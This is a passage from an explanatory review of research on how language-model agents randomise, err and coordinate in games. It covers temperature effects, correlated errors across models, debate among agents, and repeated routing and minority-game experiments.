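| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers less random, which reduces mistakes only if the right answer is already the most likely one. At temperature 0, a model can give the same wrong answer every time it receives a certain prompt.

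Such a model may still appear to choose at random when tested on many prompts. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had Google's Gemma 4 model choose between two actions at temperature 1, without reasoning first. In one version of the game, the model chose a given action in every reply when the prompt listed it first, and never when the prompt listed it second. Averaged over both orders, it chose the action exactly 50% of the time, which happens to be the equilibrium probability, although the model was not mixing.

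Raising the temperature made the answers less predictable. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8, the share of replies that gave a prompt's less common answer rose from 9% at T = 0.25 to 31% at T = 1.25. But the extra randomness pushes choices towards an even split, whether or not that is a good way to play. In a role where the equilibrium probability of an action was 12.5%, Gemma chose that action 28% of the time at T = 0.25 and 32% at T = 1.5.

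When a model reasons before answering, temperature affects every token of the reasoning. The final choice depends on which line of argument the model follows, so the formula for a single token no longer directly gives the probability of each action.

### How language models play a matching game

Foster's game is similar to Friedman and Ward's. These are the payoffs when the large prize is eight times the smallest one.

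| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row: bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, Row chooses top half the time, because that keeps Column indifferent. Column chooses left one time in eight. Raising Row's large prize should therefore change only Column's behaviour.

Foster tested six models on twelve versions of each prompt, which varied the letters that stood for the actions and their order. Each decision began a new conversation, and the prompt described the opponent only as another participant. In a second treatment, the models could request random numbers. These are the results when the models reasoned first.

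| Model | Row: top | Column: left | Row: top, with random numbers | Column: left, with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 17% | 55% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 23% | 58% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 78% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 15% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 2% | 74% | 9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 47% | 53% | 31% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |

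When playing as Row without random numbers, every model went for the large prize nearly every time. In the 2001 experiment the game comes from, 96% of people went for it too.

Top is Row's best response if Column chooses left more than 12.5% of the time. But as Column, Gemini always chose right, against which Row earns 1 from top and 2 from bottom. If Gemini played a copy of itself, it would therefore make a mistake as Row 99% of the time and lose half its possible payoff. No logit rule with correct beliefs can produce these choices.

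In the sample of replies Foster read, Gemini reasoned differently in the two roles. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize. As Row, it mostly didn't expect Column to predict this. Friedman and Ward found something similar in people, except that their player 1 often did expect the other player to predict it.

Nemotron's errors had a simpler source, the order in which the prompt listed the actions. As Column, it chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of replies. The prompt listed left first half the time, so Nemotron chose left nearly half the time, even though left loses Column about half the available payoff against a Row player who nearly always chooses top.

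Multiplying all the prizes by ten had little systematic effect, changing no model's average choices by more than 4.4 percentage points. Under a logit rule with fixed λ, the change could be much larger. For example, Qwen3.8 chose top 65% of the time when it answered immediately and the large prize was four times the smallest. If that were a logit response to the dollar amounts, multiplying the prizes by ten with beliefs unchanged would raise that share to 99.8%. Foster did not pay the models, but notes that payoff scale has little systematic effect on people in similar games either.

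Most of the remaining randomness came from the prompt. With reasoning on, Gemma chose top in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 Row prompts in which the large prize was four or eight times the smallest. When the large prize was twice the smallest, neither action had an obvious advantage, and all six models chose the first-listed action as Row in at least 96% of replies.

In all 16 Gemma replies that Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action, so these mistakes weren't failures to work out the equilibrium. In one reply, it wrote that a player in equilibrium would toss a coin, and continued "But since I have to pick one".

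### Asking a language model to act at random

Foster also removed the game and told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability. When the models reasoned first, five of the six never chose a letter they had been told to choose one time in ten, and the sixth, Nemotron, chose it 2% of the time. The models responded as if they had been asked which letter was more likely.

This matters for inertia, which depends on each agent making its own random draw. Suppose a designer writes "switch with probability 10%" into the prompts of two robots blocking each other in a corridor. If they behave like the models in Foster's task, neither would ever switch. At 90%, they would both switch every time and keep blocking each other.

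When the models were shown their own past choices, their choices were still predictable, but in a different way. At a stated probability of one half, five of the six models chose each letter about half the time, but they did so mostly by alternating, switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. At a probability of one third, Gemma chose the letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten decisions, whereas random draws would do so in about 12.

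A tool that returned random numbers worked much better. All six models used it in nearly every decision of this task, and they chose the one-in-ten letter between 7.5% and 12% of the time. The designer could also let ordinary software make the draw and tell the agent whether to update, so that the model can't get the draw wrong.

Access to the tool didn't ensure good play in the matching game, where the model decides whether to randomise. Gemma requested a number in only 7% of decisions when the large prize was four or eight times the smallest, and still chose top almost every time. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by learning each model's habits. Without random numbers, the gain ranged from 16% to 56% of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. With them, it was about 4% to 14% for four models and statistically indistinguishable from zero for Haiku and Luna.

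### What a fitted λ measures

Researchers sometimes summarise a model's play by the λ that fits it best, and read a higher λ as better strategic reasoning. The temperature formula shows why this can mislead. Suppose a model answers with one letter, and the right action pays x more than the wrong one. Let the right letter's score exceed the other's by cx + b. Here c measures how strongly the scores respond to payoffs, and b is any other preference for that letter, such as a habit of picking the first option. Setting the model's odds equal to those of the logit rule gives

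λ = c/T + b/(Tx).

Halving the temperature doubles λ, although the model hasn't changed. The second term also depends on the payoffs. If c is 0, b is 2 and T is 1, payoffs don't affect the model's choices, but the fitted λ at x = 1 is 2. If all payoffs are ten times larger, the choices stay the same and the fitted λ falls to 0.2. If the prompt lists the wrong action first instead, b becomes −2 and the model picks the wrong action 88% of the time.

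In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found such problems in their own earlier results. They had seven models play several games at temperature 1. In one game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points, but the opponent can challenge it as a bluff. The corrected estimates of λ range from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini.

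These values do not show that the models were responding to payoffs. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as every version of equilibrium or quantal response that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. They also fitted λ with a payoff formula that differed from the game's actual scoring. A test with Claude Haiku at four temperatures found bluffing rates between 50% and 65% with no clear trend, but ten games at each temperature were too few to separate the effect of temperature from that of preference.

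Their results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma show that λ = 0 does not always mean random play. Each player gains in the short run by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. The fitted λ was zero for every model with usable data, even though the models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten rather than choosing each action equally often. The fit returns zero whenever the chosen actions score no better, on average, than random ones under the assumed payoff formula, so consistent behavior that the formula does not reward can also give λ = 0.

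The wording of the prompt also had a large effect on one of two models. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on low numbers 8% of the time under the original instructions and about two-thirds of the time under two rewritten versions with the same payoffs. Claude Haiku stayed near 59% throughout. The rewritten prompts dropped the word "bluff" and also displayed the allowed claims differently, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

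The most systematic errors came from the software around the models. Some models reached the 1,024-token limit while reasoning, before they could answer, and the software silently filled in a default action. This happened on 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves in the bluffing game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the default was to defect, so the model appeared to be a ruthless strategist when it had mostly returned no answer. A deployed agent could fail in the same way, most often on the problems that require the longest reasoning.

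### What systematic errors do to the theorems

For people in simple coordination games, small random mistakes are a reasonable first approximation if one allows for intentions and individual differences. For language models, the approximation can hold in one situation and fail in another. Against a player like itself, Gemini never chose the worse action as Column but nearly always did as Row, so an average of the two rates would describe neither role.

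The average mistake rate in Lim and Neary's Game 2 was 5.7%, but one group's rate reached 79% in one situation, so the average could not serve as the upper bound on the mistake rate in Ferraioli and Penna's theorem.

Predictions about how long an equilibrium lasts also depend on who makes the mistakes. In the earlier ten-player game, leaving "all play 1" requires four players to choose action 2 at once. For that game, the table compares independent mistakes with a case in which one player always chooses action 2.

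| Players' mistakes at "all play 1" | Average mistake rate | Average wait before the group moves to action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten err 1% of the time | 1% | 500,000 rounds |
| One always errs, nine err 1% of the time | 10.9% | about 12,000 rounds |
| All ten err 10.9% of the time | 10.9% | 58 rounds |

Using the group's average mistake rate and assuming random errors, one would predict a wait of 58 rounds, but the true figure is about 12,000. Testing only one of the nine reliable players would lead to a prediction of 500,000. The constant error supplies one of the four mistakes needed but never a second.

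Systematic errors also can't be relied on to end a cycle or move a group out of a poor equilibrium. Independent random mistakes eventually do so, but with systematic errors the same prompt keeps producing the same answer.

If the bias comes from the order of the options, the designer can make the errors random by shuffling the options separately for each agent and each decision. The mistakes would then be independent, as the theorems assume, but shuffling wouldn't make them rare. For example, an agent that always picks the first of two options would err half the time.

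## Measurements of how often AI models make the same mistakes

Two agents that run the same model can err together far more often than their average error rate suggests, even if their errors on any given prompt are independent, because both are likely to err on the same prompts. Researchers have measured such shared errors on test questions and forecasts and, less conclusively, in games. Different models also share many errors, though the number depends heavily on the task.

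### One input and many inputs

When software samples two answers to the same prompt from one model, using separate random numbers, an error in one answer doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. Across many prompts, however, the errors can still be strongly correlated. Suppose two agents run a model that is wrong 90% of the time on one prompt in ten, and 1% of the time on the rest. If both agents get the same prompts, they will both be wrong about 8% of the time, compared with about 1% if their errors were uncorrelated across prompts.

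| Inputs | Share of inputs | Each agent errs | Both agents err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 9.9% | 8.1% |

For each kind of input, the chance that both agents err is the square of the chance that one does. Over all inputs, each agent errs 9.9% of the time. If their errors were independent over all inputs, both would err about 1% of the time, but they err together 8.1% of the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.80, although neither agent influences the other.

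In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured both kinds of dependence. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of two answers, measured as deviations from a model's average error on a question in the same run, had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03. Across questions, the errors had a correlation of 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models.

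Repeated sampling therefore helps very little. If any two of N answers have correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. For 30 answers this comes to 1.1 if they all come from one model and 1.7 if they come from different models. In the experiment, averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Raising the sampling temperature changed the error of a group of answers by about 1% at most.

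Independence given the input also holds only under certain conditions. Some of the runs used different versions of the prompt, and when the calculation ignored this, the correlation between answers to the same question reached 0.65 for one model. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found another source of dependence. Groups of questions tended to go right or wrong together when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. When every answer had its own seed, the test detected no such groups, although it could have missed a small one. Two agents given different prompts might therefore still err together if their software gives them the same seed.

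The distinction matters for best-response dynamics because a group at an equilibrium faces the same input repeatedly. In the earlier ten-player game, the group leaves "all play 1" when at least four players err at once. If the players run the model from the table, the group stays for about 500,000 rounds when "all play 1" is an ordinary input, but almost certainly leaves in the first round when it is a misleading one. Someone who knew only the model's average error rate and assumed independent errors would expect the group to leave after about 81 rounds.

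### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison of different models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
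|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone, but that can't explain why some pairs agree much more than others. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, for example, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

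A statistical analysis of the pairs separated the influences of developer, base architecture and accuracy. On HuggingFace, models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On Helm, models from the same developer agreed only 2.2 points more often. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed 13.5 points more often on Helm and 5 points more often on HuggingFace.

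*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often two models are both wrong when at least one is wrong from how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. Both rates matter for agents in a game with more than two actions. In a game with two actions, only one action is wrong, so the second rate is always 100% and only the first matters.

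Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market, using 20 models' ratings of real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Not all of that difference comes from errors, because firms that judged perfectly would also tend to reject the same people.

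### Whether stronger models are more alike

Simple agreement rates make accurate models look alike, because two models that are both usually right usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options, it is about 81% for two models that are each right 90% of the time, and 33% for two that are each right half the time. If the first pair agrees on 88% of questions and the second on 57%, both pairs have a κ of about 0.36. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers count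 as fairly similar.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This pattern also held within individual subjects, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of it. The finding agrees with Kim and colleagues' results, although both analyses cover multiple-choice tests and models from 2025 or earlier.

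On multiple-choice tests, stronger models have made more similar mistakes on average, but this is a poor guide to any particular pair. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from what was wanted. The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while a cluster of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. With only 62 tasks, the true correlation for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36, still far below 0.90.

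Stronger models can also make more similar errors yet fewer joint errors, because each model errs less often. In an invented example, each model in a weaker pair is wrong 40% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and they give the same answer in 45% of the cases where both are wrong. For a stronger pair, these figures are 10%, 0.7 and 75%. Both models are then wrong in about 26% of all cases for the weaker pair and 7% for the stronger pair, and they give the same wrong answer in about 11.5% and 5.5% of all cases, respectively.

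| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 25.6% | 7.3% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 16% | 1% |

The stronger pair makes fewer joint errors than the weaker pair, but assuming that the models err independently underestimates the stronger pair's joint errors by a factor of seven, and the weaker pair's by a factor of 1.6.

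### The same models on different tasks

Three measurements of Claude and Gemini models show how much correlation depends on the task, although the versions of the models differ as well.

| Task | Correlation between their errors |
|---|---|
| 62 varied tasks | 0.12 |
| Forecasts on 568 questions | 0.74 |
| Guesses at 34 statistical coefficients | 0.96–0.97 |

The second row comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found an even higher correlation, 0.82, between GPT-4o and Claude. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of the correlation may come from the events themselves, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

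The third row comes from *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), in which models guessed how strongly various factors affect an outcome before seeing the data. A factor's effect on its own can differ from its effect after accounting for the other factors, which gives the models a shared source of error. Removing this source lowered the correlation between their errors on real datasets with overlapping factors, but the correlation remained in a randomised test.

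In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models from different companies decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model, named as GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. Each was right 81% to 82% of the time. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, but would have been right about 91% of the time if the errors had been independent.

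All three models were wrong on about 114 questions, or 9.6%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 0.6%. As in the ten-player game, counts of errors shared by larger groups are a better guide than pairwise correlations to how long an equilibrium will last.

Some of these errors come from the search results, because Kota gave all three models the same ones. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*. None of the articles mentioned Powell, so all three models wrongly answered no. Another asked whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The articles implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered no because no article confirmed that the bill had become law. If each model had run its own search, at least one might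 have avoided the first error. The second error happened because all three models read the evidence cautiously.

### How much mixing models helps

An obvious remedy is to give agents different models. For models with different error rates p₁ and p₂, the earlier formula for the chance of a joint error becomes

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula to explain why mixing models from different families can do little to reduce shared errors. They tested how often two models both accept a false claim, using 15 models from five families. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal states, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method,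 the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between the models had a larger effect on the share.

Correlation matters more when errors are rare, however. This follows from the formula.

| Each model's error rate | Both err at ρ = 0.36 | Both err at ρ = 0.26 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.27% | 27% |

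At a 20% error rate, much of the total comes from the formula's first term, which doesn't depend on the correlation. At 1%, that term is negligible, so joint errors are nearly proportional to the correlation. Diversity could therefore help reliable agents more than Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest, provided it doesn't make individual agents less reliable.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with groups that each used one of those models. No mixture did significantly better than a group running only the most accurate model. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike.

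Operators often don't know the right answers, which makes shared errors hard to count. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

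### What happens when agents communicate

Once agents exchange answers, their errors can depend on one another even when the input is held fixed. Huang, Li and colleagues measured this in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026). They combined four small models with five prompt styles to make 20 agents, and had groups of them answer questions from five benchmarks. When two agents had different models and prompt styles and didn't communicate, the correlation between whether one was right and whether the other was right was typically 0.35. The table gives the estimated increase in this correlation from changing each of these conditions.

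| Change | Increase in correlation |
|---|---|
| Each agent in a chain sees all earlier answers | 0.18 |
| All agents see one another's answers, then revise | 0.12 |
| Agents in a tree see answers from the two below them | 0.07 |
| One central agent sees the others' answers | 0.01 |
| Two agents use the same model | 0.10 |
| Two agents use the same prompt style | 0.01 |

The increase tends to be larger when agents see more of one another's answers. The figure for using the same model is less certain. In the same analysis, this factor explains almost none of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with such a large effect.

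Agents can also become right together, so higher correlation isn't always harmful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a round of debate corrected 55% of the agents that had been wrong and misled only 6% of those that had been right. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the chain misled 32% of the agents that had been right and corrected 9% of those that had been wrong. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA barely changed because most agents had already been wrong.

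In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a group by 93% but left the error the answers shared almost unchanged. An observer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident without good reason.

Kota reports that discussion lowered accuracy from about 83% to 76%, and attributes this to confident models persuading others of wrong answers. The data support that explanation only weakly, because just 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed during the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Most of the drop must therefore have existed before the models saw one another's reasoning, perhaps because of some other difference between the two runs.

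### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

In ordinary quantal response equilibrium, players make noisy choices independently. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop this assumption. They start from correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by disobeying a mediator's recommendation, but allow players to forgo a limited gain from disobeying.

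Let P(a, s) be the probability that a player's recommended action is a and the others' actions are s, and let u be the player's payoff. The concept works in two steps:

1. For every player, every recommended action a and every alternative b, require that

   Σ P(a, s)[u(b, s) − u(a, s)] ≤ γ(a),

   where the sum runs over the others' possible actions s. The left side is what the player would gain on average by always playing b when told to play a. The slack γ(a) is the largest gain the player may forgo.
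2. Among all the joint distributions that meet these conditions, select the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to making every outcome equally likely.

This gives exactly one prediction for each choice of slacks. The prediction is a correlated equilibrium when there is no slack, and it makes every outcome equally likely when there is enough slack.

The concept allows correlation but doesn't necessarily predict coordination. In the corridor game, it selects separate coin tosses for every choice of slacks, because they are an equilibrium and maximize entropy by making all four outcomes equally likely.

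Zhao and colleagues tested the concept on 12 games with two players and two actions each, all of which already had data on human play. They collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from what they call six GPT-5.x deployments, though their appendix lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, each with its mini version. They also ran a three-player game with the same models. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each concept's predictions and the observed frequencies, which is zero for a perfect fit.

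| Players | Distributions fitted | Ordinary version | Correlated version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.0093 | 0.0040 | −56.9% |
| Two AI models | 432 | 0.243 | 0.235 | −3.0% |
| A person and an AI model | 144 | 0.089 | 0.100 | +12.5% |
| Three AI models | 56 | 0.632 | 0.495 | −21.6% |

Neither version describes the AI models well. In the two-player games, the correlated version's misfit is almost 60 times as large for AI pairs as for people. The correlated version has a small advantage for AI pairs, but it fits better on average in only five of the 12 games. Without the game labelled SC7, the ordinary version would have the lower average misfit.

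The correlated version is also more flexible, with four adjustable slacks in a two-player, two-action game, while the ordinary version has one precision parameter. Zhao and colleagues measured the fit on the same data they used to set these values. As a rule of thumb, each unnecessary parameter reduces the misfit by about 0.0025 when there are 200 observations, as there were for each AI pair. A distribution over four outcomes has only three free numbers, so the correlated version has the equivalent of at most about two more parameters than the ordinary one, which would reduce the misfit by about 0.005. The measured gain was 0.0073, so much of it could come from fitting noise.

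In the three-player game, the correlated version fitted better for all 56 combinations of models, and noise can't explain most of the gain. But these combinations reuse six models in a single game, so they aren't 56 independent tests. The correlated version also has nine slacks in this game, which let it match each player's own action frequencies more closely. This can improve the fit even if the players choose independently.

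The way Zhao and colleagues collected the AI decisions makes real dependence unlikely. Each request was separate and included no public signal or information about the opponent's identity or past play. They formed some of the pairs afterwards from decisions collected separately. Given the game and the prompt, the two decisions in a pair should therefore have been independent, apart from any effect of a shared order of action labels. For pairs of a person and an AI model, they multiplied the two players' separate frequencies, which rules out correlation by construction.

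The larger gain for people could reflect real dependence, since the participants played 200 rounds in fixed groups and could react to earlier rounds. But the data combine different groups. If both roles chose their first action more often in some groups than in others, their choices would be correlated in the combined data even if they were independent within every group. In the same way, two agents' errors can be correlated across inputs but not on any one input. To find out whether AI agents' choices depend on one another in play, researchers would need to give them something in common to react to, such as a public signal or a shared history.

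## Experiments with language-model agents in repeated games

Most of the measurements so far come from agents that answered separately. In a repeated game, agents see what happened in earlier rounds and respond to it, so their choices may or may not converge. In the experiments below, language models agree quickly when the game rewards matching, but they often crowd onto one option when it rewards spreading out. How the prompt presents past rounds can matter as much as the game. None of these experiments varies how closely the agents' mistakes are linked while keeping each agent's error rate fixed.

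### Two road networks

The closest comparison with people uses an experiment that Rapoport and co-authors published in 2009. In each of 40 rounds, 18 people started with 400 points, simultaneously chose a route from origin O to destination D, and paid its cost.

The first network has two routes, and each costs 210 points plus 10 for every driver on it. At equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, and each driver pays 300 points and keeps 100.

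The second network adds a free bridge between the routes. A driver who crosses it avoids both segments with a fixed cost of 210 and uses both segments whose cost is 10 times the number of drivers on them. With 18 drivers, this is at least 30 points cheaper than either original route, whatever the others do. At equilibrium, everyone therefore takes the bridge, pays 360 points and keeps only 40. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes every driver worse off.

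The first network is a small version of the earlier two-route game, in which agents overshoot when they all respond to the last round at once. The second can be solved by elimination, so error-free players reach its equilibrium in one round.

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, replaced the people with 18 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature 1. They presented past rounds in eight formats, which combine three choices:

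- a full transcript, including the agent's own earlier replies, or a summary that lists the results;
- the agent's payoff in each round, or its regret, meaning how much more the best route would have paid;
- the number of drivers on every route, or only the agent's own choice.

In the two-route network, the average split looked good in every format, with between 7.9 and 9.4 agents taking the upper route, compared with 9.02 people. The next table shows how much the split varied and the results for the network with the bridge.

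| History shown to the agents | Two routes: spread of the split | Bridge network: agents on the bridge | Bridge network: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 7.26 | 4.74 | 74% |
| Transcript, payoffs, own choices | 7.24 | 8.25 | 54% |
| Transcript, regret, everyone's choices | 6.71 | 9.90 | 45% |
| Transcript, regret, own choices | 7.99 | 17.52 | 3% |
| Summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 3.52 | 10.88 | 40% |
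| Summary, payoffs, own choices | 2.27 | 15.90 | 12% |
| Summary, regret, everyone's choices | 2.94 | 17.36 | 4% |
| Summary, regret, own choices | 2.11 | 17.71 | 2% |
| People | not comparable | 14.82 | 18% |

Goodyear and colleagues call the figures in the second column standard errors over repeated runs, but that can't be right. If a crowd swings from one route to the other, its average over 40 rounds stays near nine, so the averages of different runs can't differ by seven. The figures make sense as the typical distance from the average in a single round. Eighteen agents who tossed coins would have a spread of 2.12, and a crowd that alternated between 17–1 and 1–17 would have a spread of 8. (The paper also gives 0.01 for two standard learning algorithms that choose at random, which must measure something else.)

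The split between the two routes also supports this reading. Over the whole game, the emptier route carried about 15% of the agents when they had transcripts and about 40% when they had summaries, close to the 41% expected if each agent had tossed a coin. Agents with summaries moved closer to an even split as the rounds went on, while agents with transcripts showed little or no such progress.

### What steadied the drivers and what didn't

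Swings with a spread of 7.26 leave an agent with about 41 points per round on average instead of 100, hardly more than everyone keeps at the bridge equilibrium. Yet if the crowd swung that far every round, about 16 of the 18 agents were choosing the best response to the previous round each time.

Summaries reduced the swings but didn't prevent them. In one sample prompt in the summary format, the 18 agents split 13–5, 1–17 and 14–4 in the first three rounds. In the second round, 17 agents kept 20 points each and the other kept 180.

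Goodyear and colleagues suggest that a transcript leads agents to look only at the latest round. The researchers read one agent's final explanation in each format. One agent with a transcript expected many drivers to leave the crowded route for the other, and then switched too. This shows that an agent can predict how the others will react and still do the same, but a handful of explanations isn't enough to establish the cause.

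Hiding the other drivers' choices made agents change routes less often, but it reduced the spread of the split between routes only when agents had summaries. In principle, an agent on the two-route network loses no information when these choices are hidden, because it can work out the split from its own payoff. The format still changes what the agent attends to, and perhaps how similar the 18 prompts are.

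Showing agents their regret had no consistent effect on the two-route network, where neither route is better in the long run. It helped a great deal on the bridge network, partly because a regret of 150 directly indicates that another route would have been better, whereas an agent shown a payoff of 20 has to calculate this.

The last column of the table measures p directly, because any choice other than the bridge is a mistake whatever the others do. The same model in the same game erred in 2% of choices with one prompt format and 74% with another, while people erred in 18%. An estimate of p for an AI agent therefore applies only to the prompt that produced it.

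Goodyear and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of 2026, and they don't report how many runs they did. No one seems to have published a replication with a newer model, but a smaller experiment suggests that newer models can still crowd together.

### Copies that have to choose differently

In the minority game, an odd number of agents simultaneously choose side A or B, and those on the less crowded side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents play it for 100 rounds and analysed the last 50. Some agents ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same family. Every agent saw the winning side in each of the last three rounds and its own recent choices and payoffs.

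Winners get +1 and losers −1. The best possible split, five winners and six losers, gives an average of −0.09 per agent, and independent coin tosses give about −0.25. The fourth column below shows how much the split varied, scaled so that coin tosses give 1.

| Agents running Pro | Average payoff, Pro | Average payoff, Flash-Lite | Variance of the split | Correlation between Pro agents' choices |
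|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | 0.89 | – |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | 2.59 | 0.16 |

A group of Flash-Lite agents did about as well as coin tossers, and a group of Pro agents did clearly worse. A lone Pro agent may have had a small advantage, but six Pro agents did much worse than the five Flash-Lite agents they played against.

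A shared history alone can produce this correlation. Chong and colleagues estimate that, given the last three results, a Pro agent chooses its more likely side about 74% of the time. If two copies favor the same side and then choose independently, their choices have a correlation of (2 × 0.737 − 1)², or 0.22, which is close to what they measured. As in the previous section, errors are independent for any one input but correlated across inputs. In a repeated game, the agents all receive much the same input in every round because they see the same public history.

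A modest correlation between agents' choices raises the variance more in a larger group. With N agents whose choices have an average correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ, on a scale where independent choices give 1. At ρ = 0.16, that is 2.6 for 11 agents and 17 for 101.

Chong and colleagues compared two predictions for the group with six Pro agents. The Pro agents should earn 0.30 less than the Flash-Lite agents if they ignore one another and all bet against the way the Flash-Lite agents lean, and 0.36 more if they split between the sides as well as possible. They earned 0.33 less. But a shared rule that ignores the Flash-Lite agents would also put them 0.28 behind, because six of 11 agents are a majority whichever side they lean towards. The result is therefore evidence that the Pro agents crowd onto the same side, but not of how they reason.

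As a possible remedy, each agent also received a private random number between 0 and 1, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but it hardly changed when there were three. With six Pro agents, the variance of the split fell from 1.60 to 1.06, but they still earned 0.24 less than the others.

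Most choices weren't based on the random number. The obvious rule is to choose A when the number is below one half, and Pro agents' choices fitted it 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Foster also found that models with access to random numbers didn't always use them well in one-shot games.

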